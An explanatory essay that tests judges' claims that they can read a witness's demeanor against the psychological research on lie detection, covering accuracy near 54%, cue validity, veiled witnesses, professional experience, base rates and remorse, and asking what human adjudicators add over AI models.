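# What Human Adjudicators Add That AI Models Lack, Judged Against the Evidence on Lie Detection

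## What do human adjudicators say they see that a model cannot?

An adjudicator is anyone with authority to decide a person's case, such as a judge, juror, tribunal member, arbitrator, or officer who rules on asylum or benefits claims. Adjudicators read files, hear the people concerned and decide, usually giving reasons. Computers now do parts of this work. Some American courts use risk assessments, which turn recorded facts about a defendant into a score that predicts an outcome, such as failure to appear in court. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, can read a whole case file and write a decision. Legislatures and courts therefore have to settle which decisions still need a human and what that human is there to do.

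John Roberts, Chief Justice of the United States, devoted his 2023 annual report to AI. According to *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary* (Howe, 2023), he rejected any suggestion that judges were about to become obsolete. Roberts contrasted their work with calling the lines at tennis, which many tournaments now leave to optical technology, because a serve is either in or out while legal decisions often fall in gray areas. His example of what a judge sees, in a passage that the typographer and lawyer Matthew Butterick reproduces in a commentary, was allocution, the statement a defendant may make to the judge before sentencing. Roberts wrote that judges measure the sincerity of that statement, and that much can depend on a quivering voice, "a bead of sweat" or "a fleeting break in eye contact."

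Roberts wrote only that outcomes can depend on signs such as sweat and wavering eyes, and that most people trust humans more than machines to notice them and draw the right inferences. He did not claim that judges who watch for these signs get sincerity right, and both of his statements could be true of a court whose inferences were mostly wrong. His example also concerns remorse, which is harder to check than testimony because a bank record may later show that a witness lied, but no comparable record shows what a defendant felt. Butterick expected AI successors to the lie detector to be marketed as more reliable, and so to challenge people's greater trust in humans.

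Other judges have since been blunter. In October 2025 Surya Kant, then a justice of India's Supreme Court, told a lawyers' conference in Sri Lanka that AI "cannot perceive the tremor in a witness's voice" (LiveLaw, *AI Can Aid Lawyers & Judges, Can't Replace Them*). By June 2026 he was Chief Justice of India. In a speech in Moscow, he listed assessing witness credibility among the things AI cannot do and said India's draft rules on AI in the courts reflect that limit (The Pioneer, *Justice must remain a human endeavour*, 2026). Malaysia's Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh, also counted weighing credibility among a judge's human responsibilities (The Star, *No substitute for judicial wisdom*, 2025).

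Statements like these confuse demeanor, credibility and veracity. Demeanor is how a person looks, sounds and behaves while speaking. Credibility is how far other people believe his account. Veracity is whether he is telling the truth as he knows it. A refugee who stares at the floor and stammers through a true story has veracity but little credibility, while a practiced fraudster may be believed when he lies. When a judge reports that a witness's manner gave him away, the judge has observed only that the witness's demeanor changed how credible he seemed. That doesn't establish whether the witness was lying, and the judge may never find out.

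### Legal rules that rest on demeanor

The belief is far older than AI, and judges and legislators have built rules on it. The most pervasive rule concerns appeals. Appeal judges normally work from a transcript and are reluctant to overturn findings of fact by a trial judge who saw the witnesses. Lord Leggatt, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, traced the reasoning in a 2022 lecture, *Would you believe it?* In *Clarke v Edinburgh Tramways* (1919), Lord Shaw held that a witness's hesitations, and even "the turns of an eyelid," could leave an impression on the trial judge that would be missing from the printed page. In the *Hontestroom* case (1927), Lord Sumner described appeal judges as being in "a permanent position of disadvantage." He held that they should not reverse the trial judge unless the trial judge had failed to use the advantage of seeing the witnesses or had plainly misused it.

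The US Supreme Court took the same view in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a sex discrimination case about the hiring of a town's recreation director. Federal appeal courts must accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous. The justices required still more deference where the findings depend on whom the judge believed, reasoning that only the trial judge can be aware of variations in demeanor and tone of voice. They also reasoned that trial judges gain expertise by finding facts every day, and that a second full review on appeal would take up a great deal of the courts' resources and add little accuracy. Deference could therefore survive in a weaker form even if courts stopped relying on demeanor. The current rule also makes one kind of mistake hard to correct, because an appeal court cannot see a witness's face to check whether the trial judge misread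 it.

Courts have even limited religious freedom because they believe demeanor helps in judging credibility. In *R v NS* (2012), the complainant in a sexual assault prosecution wore a niqab, a veil that covers the face apart from the eyes, and the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether a judge could make her take it off to testify. As Leggatt recounts, the members of the court reached different conclusions, but all of them accepted that demeanor matters in judging credibility, and so saw a conflict between the witness's religious freedom and the defendant's right to a fair trial. The majority held that where a witness's evidence is important to the prosecution and her credibility is in issue, the balance may favor ordering her to remove the veil. Chief Justice McLachlin defended the premise as "the accepted judicial view," "backed by centuries of practice." A year later, a London judge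 refused to let a defendant give evidence in a niqab because he considered it crucial for the jury to see her. In an English family case of 2006, the court had found a gentler solution, letting the petitioner unveil before a female judge while her own barrister, the only man in the room, hid behind an umbrella.

In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 allows an immigration judge deciding whether to believe an asylum applicant to consider the applicant's demeanor, candor and responsiveness, along with the plausibility of the account and its consistency with earlier statements and other evidence. The judge has to consider all the circumstances, but demeanor can still weigh heavily. People who flee persecution often arrive without documents, so their own testimony is most of the case, and many give it through an interpreter. If the claim fails because the judge did not believe the applicant,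 a federal appeals court must accept that finding unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to conclude the opposite.

Leggatt objected that precedent cannot settle whether watching a witness helps a judge spot lies, because that is an empirical question. He argued that judges who restrict a woman's religious freedom on the assumption that it does owe her some evidence. He added that the logic of the veil cases would also bar blind people from serving as judges or jurors, which nobody proposes. Before he spoke, the organizers polled about 200 audience members, and 85% thought demeanor might offer important information about a witness's honesty.

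Psychologists have tested the claim many times, and people who judge lies from the speaker's manner are right about 54% of the time. Guessing would score 50% in the usual experiment, which contains equal numbers of lies and truths. Suppose a share *b* of the statements are lies (the base rate), and a guesser calls a share *q* of all statements lies, regardless of which are true. The guesser's expected accuracy is *bq* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*). When *b* is one half, this equals one half for every value of *q*, so tossing a coin and believing everybody both score 50%. If only one statement in ten is a lie, believing everybody scores 90% but catches no liars. A percentage of correct judgments therefore means little without the base rate, and no court knows what share of the statements it hears are lies.

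### The other contributions judges claim

If demeanor were the whole case for human adjudicators, a single body of research could decide it. But judges and lawyers claim several other things for themselves, and some of these have nothing to do with watching faces. Together with demeanor, the claimed contributions are these:

- Reading demeanor. Besides the signs that Roberts listed, this includes a looser sense of the person. The retired UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sumption counts "impression" among the parts of judging that go beyond analytical logic, in an article that Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarized.

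- Questioning. Sir Robert Buckland, in *AI, Judges and Judgement*, retells the story of King Solomon, who proposed to cut a child in two and gave it to the woman who begged him not to. Buckland, a British politician who has also sat as a part-time judge, treats this as a judgment of credibility founded on shared human emotion. It is at least as much a feat of questioning. Solomon did not need to study either woman's face, because he had thought of a proposal to which a mother and an impostor would give different answers.

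- Private information, meaning facts available to the human decision-maker but not recorded in the algorithm's data. A bail judge may learn in the hearing that the defendant's sister has offered to drive him to court, which no field in a risk assessment covers. Buckland presses a related point of principle: a prosecution should rest on facts about the individual and not on correlations among people who resemble him.

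- Sound judgment of argument. Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, in *Judicial Responsibility in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that judges must balance considerations that may have no common measure, decide when a case is exceptional, and choose between equally plausible readings of the law. He does not think that finding patterns in past cases is enough for any of this.

- Catching the machine's errors. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for small construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. The system drafts an award and a human arbitrator reviews it. This is a form of human oversight, a requirement that a person make, review or be able to stop a decision in which an AI system takes part. The European Union's AI Act imposes such a requirement on AI systems that help judges decide cases.

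- Answerability and mercy. In March 2026 Surya Kant gave empathy, compassion and accountability as the qualities that AI lacks, according to LiveLaw's *AI Doesn't Have Qualities Of A Judge* (2026). Menon's version is about the people in the courtroom, who should feel that someone has heard them and has understood what the decision will do to their lives.

These claims come mostly from judges, who have an interest in the answer. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, acknowledged this to lawyers in Sydney in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), warning that the profession would lose public confidence if it appeared "protectionist or self-serving" in the face of capable machines. The judges may be right, but their confidence in their ability to read people is poor evidence that they have it.

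### Three questions for each claim

Judges might be mistaken in believing that they read witnesses well or that they would notice a flawed draft. Vos has doubts about whether they would notice one. He predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 machine-made decisions will come under economic and time pressure to approve them. Menon warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Formal oversight by a judge may therefore add nothing to the decision.

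A human adjudicator's contribution may improve the decision or serve another purpose of the proceeding. To the extent that a trial is a search for the facts, a contribution counts only if it makes the result more accurate. Vos's case for human judges depends little on accuracy. He expects machine decisions to become at least as reliable as human ones, and he is content for commercial parties to choose them. He opposes a court imposing a machine's decision on someone who has not given informed consent. He bases this on the right to an "independent and impartial tribunal" under the European Convention on Human Rights. In his view an AI can probably never be such a tribunal, though he acknowledges that others disagree. Evidence about error rates cannot refute this kind of argument. But a judge cannot use the argument to defend his reading of a witness's eyes, because that is a claim about getting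 the facts right.

The claim that a model "cannot perceive the tremor" is true of a model that receives only a transcript, but not obviously true of one that receives the sound recording, and many current models accept sound and images. Claims about what AI cannot do also go out of date quickly. Law360's *Judges Say AI Can't Replace Human Judgment In Courts* (2025) reported that the US district judge Joy Conti told a legal technology conference that year that AI could not see the nuances of the facts in a case and that its expanded use in the courts was at least four to five years away. The American Arbitration Association announced its AI arbitrator that December, though for private disputes of modest value. Western Australia's Chief Justice, Peter Quinlan, has gone furthest in conceding that AI might match or surpass judges. *The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026)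 reported his fear that AI might one day produce outcomes more predictable and fairer than human judges ever could, and equally learned. He thought it would still lack conscious experience.

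## How well can people tell a lie from the speaker's manner?

Psychologists test lie detection in much the same way in each experiment. They record people telling the truth or lying, usually about their opinions or about events they have seen or taken part in. Observers who have never met the speakers watch the recordings and judge whether each statement is a lie. Usually half of them are. Because the experimenters told the speakers when to lie, they can check whether each judgment is right, which a court can hardly ever do with its own.

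In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined all the English-language research of this kind they could find. The 206 documents, the oldest from 1941, covered 24,483 observers judging 6,651 statements. Bond and DePaulo left out experiments where the observers had received training, knew the speakers or could use an aid such as a polygraph. In a typical experiment, about 41 observers each judged 16 statements from 16 different speakers, and a statement lasted 52 seconds.

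In the research behind the 54% average, observers correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies. They wrongly called the other 39% of the true statements lies. Overall, they judged about 56% of statements to be true. Psychologists use the term "truth bias" for this tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are.

Few groups of observers did much better than the 54% average. Of the 292 groups for which Bond and DePaulo had percentage scores, half scored between 50% and 58%, and fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but the extreme scores came from groups that made few judgments, where luck counts for more. In the largest experiment, with 10,304 judgments, observers scored 54.3%. After removing the variation expected from the chance selection of observers, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true standard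 deviation between experiments was about 4.5 percentage points. If that variation follows a bell curve, about 95% of experiments would have a true accuracy between 45% and 63%.

Bond and DePaulo allowed that people have some ability to tell lies from truths. They measured the gap between how observers judged truths and lies against the differences among observers, and it came to about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in social psychology. This is compatible with 54% accuracy because observers differ so little from one another that a small gap looks large by comparison. But the percentage is the better measure for a witness whose case depends on the verdict, because the witness needs to know how often such verdicts are right.

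Speakers also overestimate how much their manner reveals. In a later experiment, reported in *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded one true and one false account of a news event, and both they and the viewers had a financial incentive to succeed. The students expected viewers to believe their true videos 67% of the time and their false ones 51% of the time, but the viewers did little better than chance. An honest witness, like the judge, may therefore be wrong to expect that his sincerity will show.

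### Sight, sound and transcripts

Seeing a speaker without hearing him barely helps people detect lies, although the judges who defend demeanor talk mostly about what they see. In experiments where observers only saw the speaker, Bond and DePaulo found an average accuracy of 50.5%, practically the same as guessing. The average was 53.0% when observers only heard the speaker and 54.0% when they both saw and heard him.

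These averages come from different experiments, which may have differed in ways other than the medium. Fifty experiments offer a fairer test because the researchers varied the medium themselves. Observers again did worse with silent video than with sound alone, video with sound, or a written transcript. Bond and DePaulo found no significant difference in accuracy among the other three. Observers who saw only the speaker's face had almost no ability to tell lies from truths.

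This is a problem for the rule that appeal judges should defer to the trial judge because the trial judge saw the witness. An appeal judge who reads the transcript may miss very little that would help her detect a lie. The results also don't show that an AI model working from text is at a disadvantage because it can't see the speaker's face. The evidence on transcripts is weaker than the rest, since only ten comparisons set them against silent video, and failing to find a difference does not prove that none exists. Still, experiments with video don't show the clear advantage over experiments without it that we would expect if facial expressions helped observers much.

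A trial judge has other advantages over somebody who watches one short clip. She may observe a witness for hours and speak to him directly. Bond and DePaulo found that earlier exposure to a speaker helped a little, raising accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9% in experiments that tested this. Talking to the speaker did not significantly improve accuracy compared with watching somebody else do it, although people were more inclined to believe a person they were talking to. Purposeful questioning differs from simply talking to the speaker because it can change what the speaker says.

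### Why accuracy is so low

A cue is an observable feature of speech or behavior that people take as a sign of lying or honesty. Observers might fail because they look for the wrong cues, or because liars and honest people behave so similarly that few good cues exist. The first explanation was long popular, and surveys seemed to support it. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they could tell someone was lying, the most common answer in 51 of those countries was that liars avoid eye contact.

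A speaker's manner is a poor guide to whether they are lying. In 2003, Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 120 studies of 158 possible cues and found that most had little or no relation to lying. Liars tended to speak in a higher pitch and give fewer details, and their stories made somewhat less sense. Fidgeting, blushing and stumbling over words were not reliable signs.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, compared these results with a new meta-analysis of the cues associated with being disbelieved. The table gives some of their correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. A negative figure in the middle column means observers more often believed speakers who showed more of the cue. A negative figure in the last column means speakers showed less of the cue when they lied.

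| Cue | Relation to being judged a liar | Relation to actually lying |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Looking away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Seeming nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Higher-pitched voice | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Giving more details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Telling a plausible story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Seeming competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |

The zero for eye contact comes from 32 studies with 1,491 speakers. The figure for competence is much less certain because it comes from only three studies with 90 speakers. A few broad impressions were better cues to lying. For example, speakers who seemed uncooperative were more likely to be lying, with a correlation of 0.32, though this figure also comes from only three studies. Two of the more useful cues in the table, detail and plausibility, are features of what the speaker says, so a judge can find them in a transcript.

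Observers relied on eye contact less than the surveys suggest. They disbelieved people who looked away, but their judgments were much more strongly related to how competent the speaker seemed. People may not know why they disbelieve someone. This matters in court because judges have to give reasons. A judge may sincerely write that he disbelieved a witness for not meeting his eye when that had little to do with it, and an appeal court can examine only the reason he wrote down.

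To find out whether observers' choice of cues or the weakness of the cues does more to limit accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used a lens model. The psychologist Egon Brunswik devised this method for studying how people judge something they can't observe directly, as when a doctor judges from symptoms whether a patient has cancer. In this case the thing that observers can't see is whether the speaker is lying, and they view it through the "lens" of his behavior. The model breaks accuracy down into three correlations:

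- How well the cues predict lying, when a statistical formula combines them in the best way. Hartwig and Bond put this at 0.36.
- How well the cues predict the observers' verdicts. This was 0.63. A low figure would mean that observers used the cues inconsistently or responded to something else.
- How closely the formula's predictions of lying match its predictions of the verdicts. This was 0.93, so observers gave the cues roughly the right relative weights.

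If the errors in the two sets of predictions are unrelated, accuracy is the product of the three:

0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21

The 0.21 is the correlation between lying and being judged a liar. If observers weighted the cues perfectly, raising the last factor to 1, accuracy would rise only to 0.23. If they also applied those weights with perfect consistency, it would reach its maximum of 0.36. In research on other kinds of human judgment, the cues predict the thing being judged with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, the same imperfect observers would reach 0.47. The weakness of the cues therefore limits accuracy far more than people's choice of cues does.

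The 0.93 is the least certain of these figures. Hartwig and Bond could not calculate it from individual studies, so they inferred it from the other figures. If the errors are related as closely as they are in other fields, it would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Observers would then have more room to improve how they use cues, but the weakness of the cues would still limit accuracy more. More direct evidence also indicates that observers do not choose cues badly. In 25 groups of speakers, researchers measured both which cues were associated with lying and which were associated with being disbelieved. The two sets of cues largely matched, with a correlation of 0.72.

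Teaching judges which cues to watch for therefore helps little. Hartwig and Bond concluded that it is better to make liars and truth-tellers behave more differently.

In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine gives a similar account of why observers fail. He accepts that people fidget, change their gaze and give more or fewer details, and that researchers can count these behaviors. But he explains elsewhere that a cue which separates lies from truths in one experiment does not do so reliably for other people, at other times or in other situations. Too many things besides lying affect how a person behaves. An asylum applicant may hesitate because she is inventing a story, or because she is recalling a rape through an interpreter.

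### People who look honest

In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo tested whether the averages hide a few gifted observers. Observers barely differed in their skill at telling lies from truths. They differed more in credulity, meaning how ready they were to believe anyone. The largest differences were among the speakers, some of whom looked more honest than others whether or not they were lying.

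Levine attributes looking honest to a combination of 11 behaviors and impressions, and finds that for most people it has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. In a series of experiments published in 2011, he and seven colleagues selected speakers by their manner. Some observers judged truth-tellers who looked honest and liars who looked dishonest. Others judged speakers whose manner was misleading, such as truth-tellers who looked shifty. Observers did well with the first set of speakers and badly with the second.

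An invented example shows why this produces scores near 50% when the two kinds of speaker are mixed. Suppose observers believe 80% of the people who look honest and 30% of those who look dishonest, whether or not those people are lying. With equal numbers of lies and truths, observers who see only matched speakers are right about 80% of the truth-tellers and 70% of the liars, or 75% overall. Observers who see only mismatched speakers are right about 30% of the truth-tellers and 20% of the liars, or 25% overall. The two scores add up to 100% whatever the starting figures. If manner has nothing to do with honesty, the population contains as many mismatched speakers as matched ones, and accuracy is exactly 50%.

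Levine suggests that the last few percentage points come from a small number of very bad liars who give themselves away. The arithmetic is plausible. Observers believed 61% of true statements. If they believed ordinary lies just as often, about 13% of lies would have to be obvious to every observer for them to catch 47% of all lies. It is less clear that the same people give themselves away every time. An analysis of more than 45,000 judgments, with several statements from each speaker, found that some statements were easier to judge correctly than others, but did not find that some speakers were easier to judge.

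For a court, errors caused by the speaker's manner are worse than random ones. Random errors would tend to cancel out if several judges heard the same witness. But a truthful man who looks evasive will look that way to every judge, so a panel of three may unanimously disbelieve him. Their agreement would show that he makes a bad impression, but it would be weak evidence that he lied. The same panel may also unanimously believe a skilled fraudster who seems honest.

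### Veiled witnesses

Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016), in *Less is more?*, tested the assumption behind the court rulings on face veils. They assigned women at random to lie or tell the truth while wearing a niqab, a hijab (which covers the head but not the face) or no veil. In the first study, 232 people in Canada judged veiled women more accurately than unveiled ones. The second study, with 291 people in Canada, Britain and the Netherlands, partly replicated this result.

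Observers were also more accurate when the women wore a hijab, which does not hide the face, so hiding the face cannot be the whole explanation. A separate experiment, *Detecting lies in veiled witnesses*, in which 90 people judged 60 women, found that veiling had no significant effect on accuracy, though observers paid more attention to what women in niqabs said. These findings do not justify requiring witnesses to wear veils in court, but neither set of results supports the judges' assumption, in *R v NS* for instance, that a niqab makes lies harder to detect.

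Not everyone accepts that laboratory research can settle what courts should do. In 2017 Snook, McCardle, Fahmy and House argued that the Supreme Court of Canada had no sound basis for its position on using nonverbal behavior to assess credibility. Denault and Jupe, in *Detecting deceit during trials*, replied that the four had overlooked distinctive characteristics of trials and some additional research. Trials differ from the usual experiment in that witnesses testify for longer, lawyers challenge them, and the judge hears other evidence.

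Seeing a witness may also serve purposes other than catching lies. A lawyer who notices that a witness looks puzzled can rephrase the question, and a judge can see when someone is too distressed to continue. These benefits to communication and fairness are good reasons to prefer a hearing in person, and they could justify some concern about a covered face. However, they are not the evidence about lie detection that Leggatt asked for.

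### What a verdict of "lying" is worth

Even a weak ability to detect lies provides some evidence. The strength of a "lying" verdict depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of lies that observers call lies divided by the share of truths that they call lies. In Bond and DePaulo's data, these shares were 47% and 39%, so the ratio is about 1.2. Multiplying the prior odds that the speaker is lying by this ratio gives the odds after the verdict. Even odds become 1.2 to 1, a probability of about 55%. Bond and DePaulo also measured this probability directly in the experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths, where a "lying" verdict was correct 56% of the time.

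Outside the laboratory, the share of speakers who are lying may be far from half. Suppose that 1,000 witnesses testify and 10% of them lie. An observer with average ability will judge 47 of the 100 liars and 351 of the 900 honest witnesses to be lying. Only about 12% of the 398 people he judges to be lying are actually lying, compared with 10% of all the witnesses. Including the 53 liars he believes, he makes 404 mistakes, whereas someone who believed every witness would make 100.

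Adding observers would not make the method reliable. At this likelihood ratio, about twelve observers, judging independently, would all have to call the witness a liar to raise the probability that he is lying from 10% to 50%. Twelve jurors who watch the same nervous man are not independent, because his manner affects all of them.

Where lies are common, the observer can make the opposite mistake. If 90% of witnesses lied, about 92% of the people he called liars would be lying. He might well take this as proof of his skill, though he could have been right 90% of the time by calling everyone a liar. An official in such a setting will often be proved right even if he is no better than other people at detecting lies from a speaker's manner.

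Because of truth bias, observers usually do better on true statements than on lies, which researchers call the veracity effect. The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine turned this into a simple model. If *b* is the share of statements that are lies, overall accuracy is:

0.61 × (1 − *b*) + 0.47 × *b*

The two decimals are Bond and DePaulo's averages for truths and lies, and other observers would have different ones. With these averages, accuracy is about 60% when one statement in ten is a lie and 48% when nine in ten are, even though the observers are equally skilled in both cases. In *The Effects of Truth–Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (2014), Levine and four colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 568 people in total. Accuracy rose steadily as the share of honest statements increased, both for people who took part in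 the conversation and for those who only watched it.

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), by Levine and Kim Serota, reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data to examine truth bias and the effects of making half of the statements lies, as nearly all studies do. An even split makes chance easy to calculate, but it also means that the 54% figure comes from conditions unlike ordinary life. Levine argues that most everyday communication is honest, so believing people is normally sensible, even though an occasional liar may fool us.

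The calculations above also assume that an observer is equally suspicious whatever the base rate, which is unlikely to be true of real officials. Someone who thinks that most asylum applicants lie will probably call more of them liars, and so will catch more of the real liars but also disbelieve more honest applicants. Across the experiments, Bond and DePaulo found that groups that caught more lies tended to recognize fewer truths, with a correlation of −0.53. Most of the variation came from how suspicious the observers were, and very little from how well they could tell lies from truths.

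Other information can help people detect lies much more than demeanor does. Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, created an incentive that predicted when people would lie. Observers who knew about the incentive and saw the speaker's behavior could separate lies from truths almost perfectly. Courts will seldom find it so easy, because a genuine refugee and an impostor both want to stay, and innocent and guilty defendants both want an acquittal. But the usual experiment leaves out this kind of information altogether. Bond and DePaulo acknowledged this as a limit of the research they had combined, in which observers had to decide on the spot, without knowing the speaker's motives or having time to gather more information. When people describe how they discovered a lie in real life, they rarely mention the liar's behavior at the time. They more often say that it took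 days, weeks or months, and that they learned the truth from physical evidence, someone else, or a confession.

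## Do experience, high stakes or a real courtroom change the result?

Most of the observers in these experiments were students. They watched strangers tell lies that seldom mattered much, and they had no other evidence to consider. A judge who has heard witnesses for twenty years could fairly object that her work is nothing like this.

### Professionals and training

Researchers have given the same kind of test to police officers, judges, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors. Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which professionals and lay people judged the same statements. The professionals did worse by 0.025 standard deviations, a difference so small that chance could easily produce it. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 people, finding no significant relation between accuracy and experience, age,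 education or confidence. A judge who feels certain that a witness is lying therefore has no good reason to trust that feeling.

Professionals may be more suspicious than lay people. Across all the research, they judged 52% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for lay people. The difference was not significant where both groups judged the same statements. Bond and DePaulo note that student judges were often judging fellow students, whereas professionals were usually judging outsiders.

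Experience may teach so little because judges rarely find out when they were wrong. An immigration judge who disbelieves an applicant usually doesn't find out whether the story was true, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. The psychologist Paul Ekman, known for his work on facial expressions, also lists poor feedback among the reasons people fail to detect lies.

Some professionals may even rely on demeanor more than lay people do. Leggatt reports that in Levine's experiments, US government agents trained in lie detection scored as high as 96% when honest speakers looked honest and liars looked dishonest. But liars who looked honest fooled the most experienced agents 85% of the time, more often than any other group.

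Training people to detect lies helps a little. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies comparing trained people with a control group and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. On a test of 16 statements, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points in scores, so the average gain would be about four points. Trainees caught more lies but hardly improved at recognizing true statements. The gains were larger when the training dealt with what speakers say, and small when it dealt with their manner.

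Matsumoto (2012) is more optimistic about training, noting that most of the courses in an early review lasted less than an hour or taught unsubstantiated cues. A later review of nine more studies reported much larger gains. Matsumoto's article appears on the website of Humintell, a company that sells such training. One well-known course teaches people to spot micro-expressions, fleeting facial movements that supposedly betray a hidden emotion. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to this course, a bogus course or no training. Those who took the real course were no better at detecting lies than the others.

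If courts want to train judges, they would therefore do better to teach them how to analyze a witness's account. Judges could apply most of that training to a transcript.

### Serious lies

Ekman and Wallace Friesen argued in 1969 that lies are harder to hide when the stakes and emotions are high. The liar has to conceal his original feelings as well as his guilt, shame or anxiety about lying, and some of these feelings may show. Ekman has since stressed that no sign of lying is foolproof. But if he is right about stakes, experiments with trivial lies underestimate what a judge can see when a defendant faces prison.

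Bond and DePaulo found 20 studies that varied how motivated speakers were to be believed. Observers were better at telling lies from truths when speakers were more motivated, by about 0.17 standard deviations, which gives Ekman some support. Across all the studies, however, accuracy was 53.4% when speakers had no incentive and 53.9% when they had one, which is not a significant difference.

Motivation also made speakers look less honest. Observers who watched silent video believed 54% of the statements from unmotivated speakers but only 47% of those from motivated ones, counting liars and truth-tellers together. Observers who only heard the speaker showed no such effect. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear they won't be believed start to look like the stereotypical liar. An honest asylum applicant has good reason to fear this, so high stakes may make her less credible without making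 liars much easier to detect.

Experimenters can't threaten people with deportation or a life sentence, but some have used recordings of real suspects. In *Detecting True Lies* (2004), Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull showed 99 British police officers clips from police interviews in which other evidence had established the truth. The officers were right about 65% of the time. Those who reported more experience of interviewing suspects did better, as did those who said they attended to the suspect's story. Officers who mentioned stereotypical cues such as gaze and fidgeting did worse.

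This is probably the best evidence that laboratory experiments understate what professionals can do. But there were only 14 suspects, and no lay people judged the same clips, so it is hard to tell whether the officers were skilled or these suspects were easy to read. The officers still got about one judgment in three wrong.

Courts also give liars time to prepare, which they often lack elsewhere. Witnesses usually have months, and Bond and DePaulo found that prepared lies were about 0.14 standard deviations harder to detect than unprepared ones.

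### Gifted observers and gut feelings

Even if most judges can't tell when witnesses are lying, researchers disagree about whether a few people can. In 2004 Maureen O'Sullivan and Ekman reported finding 29 "wizards" of lie detection after testing thousands of people. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the results.

Their objection is easier to see with invented numbers. On a test of 20 statements, someone with a 54% chance of judging each one correctly has about a 1.5% chance of getting at least 16 (80%) right. If 10,000 such people took the test, about 150 would score that high without any special gift. We would expect only two or three of those 150 to do it again on a second, equally hard test. High scorers therefore need to be retested, on a test long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

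In a 2008 analysis, Bond and DePaulo found little evidence from ordinary experiments that some people are exceptionally good at detecting lies. Leggatt reports that in 88 studies the gap between the best and worst observers averaged 44.4 percentage points. If everyone had the same ability, chance alone would have produced a gap of 44.2 points.

Gary Bond (not Charles Bond) looked for expert lie detectors among students and law enforcement personnel who watched statements by paroled felons. He found two, both Native American women who worked as correctional officers. They scored over 80% on the first assessment and 90% on the second. Luck can't easily explain those scores, so a few people may be very good at detecting lies, at least from the kind of speaker they meet at work. But courts don't test judges for this rare ability before appointing them, and confidence is no guide to accuracy,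 so a witness can't tell whether a judge who believes he has it really does.

Another possibility is that people detect lies without knowing it. Leanne ten Brinke, Dayna Stimson and Dana Carney tested this in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014). They showed people videos of suspects in a staged theft, some of whom were lying. The viewers could not tell who the liars were when asked directly. But in a reaction-time task, they linked words about dishonesty more readily with the liars' faces than with the truth-tellers' faces.

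Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg reanalyzed the data in 2015 and argued that a difference in average reaction times did not amount to detecting lies, because such a difference can be statistically significant and still be far too small to sort individual liars from truth-tellers. In other research, people seemed to judge lies better if they did a distracting task before deciding, which supposedly let their unconscious minds work on the problem. Wen Ying Moi and David Shanks tried to reproduce that result in two experiments with 226 people and found no significant benefit.

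Hartwig and Bond concluded that people's intuitions about lying are more accurate than their stated beliefs. But people can't use intuition to get information that the speaker's behavior doesn't contain.

### What experiments leave out

Trials are long, and the judge hears other evidence. Length alone does not seem to help much, since Leggatt notes that longer observation was not associated with greater accuracy. The other evidence matters more. Aamodt and Custer warn that their results may partly reflect artificial tasks. Outside the laboratory, people often judge that someone is lying because their story makes no sense, they do not answer the question, or they contradict themselves or somebody else. According to Aamodt and Custer, lies are easiest to detect when the observer knows how the speaker normally behaves, the answers are spontaneous and the speaker faces a penalty for getting caught.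 Most experiments lacked these conditions.

So we can't tell from laboratory research how often judges reach the right result at the end of a trial. They may do much better than 54%. But if a judge catches a lie by comparing testimony with a phone bill, that doesn't show that watching the witness helped. To test whether watching helps, researchers would need to give two groups of adjudicators the whole case but let only one group see the witnesses.

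They would also need cases in which they knew who was lying, and such cases are hard to find. A conviction does not prove that the defendant's denial was a lie, because the jury may have convicted him for looking dishonest. Some confessions are false. DNA or video may settle the question, but cases with such evidence seldom depend on whether the judge believes a witness. Demeanor may be more useful in court than in the laboratory, but nobody has shown that it is.

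### Remorse

Roberts's example was a defendant telling the judge that he was sorry, rather than a witness describing an event. Remorse is a separate question, with thinner evidence. In *Remorse and Criminal Justice* (2016), the law professor Susan Bandes reviewed that evidence and found that a defendant's apparent lack of remorse is one of the strongest influences on sentencing, including in death penalty cases, yet there is no evidence that anyone can evaluate remorse accurately in a courtroom. There is also little evidence that remorseful offenders are more likely to obey the law in future.

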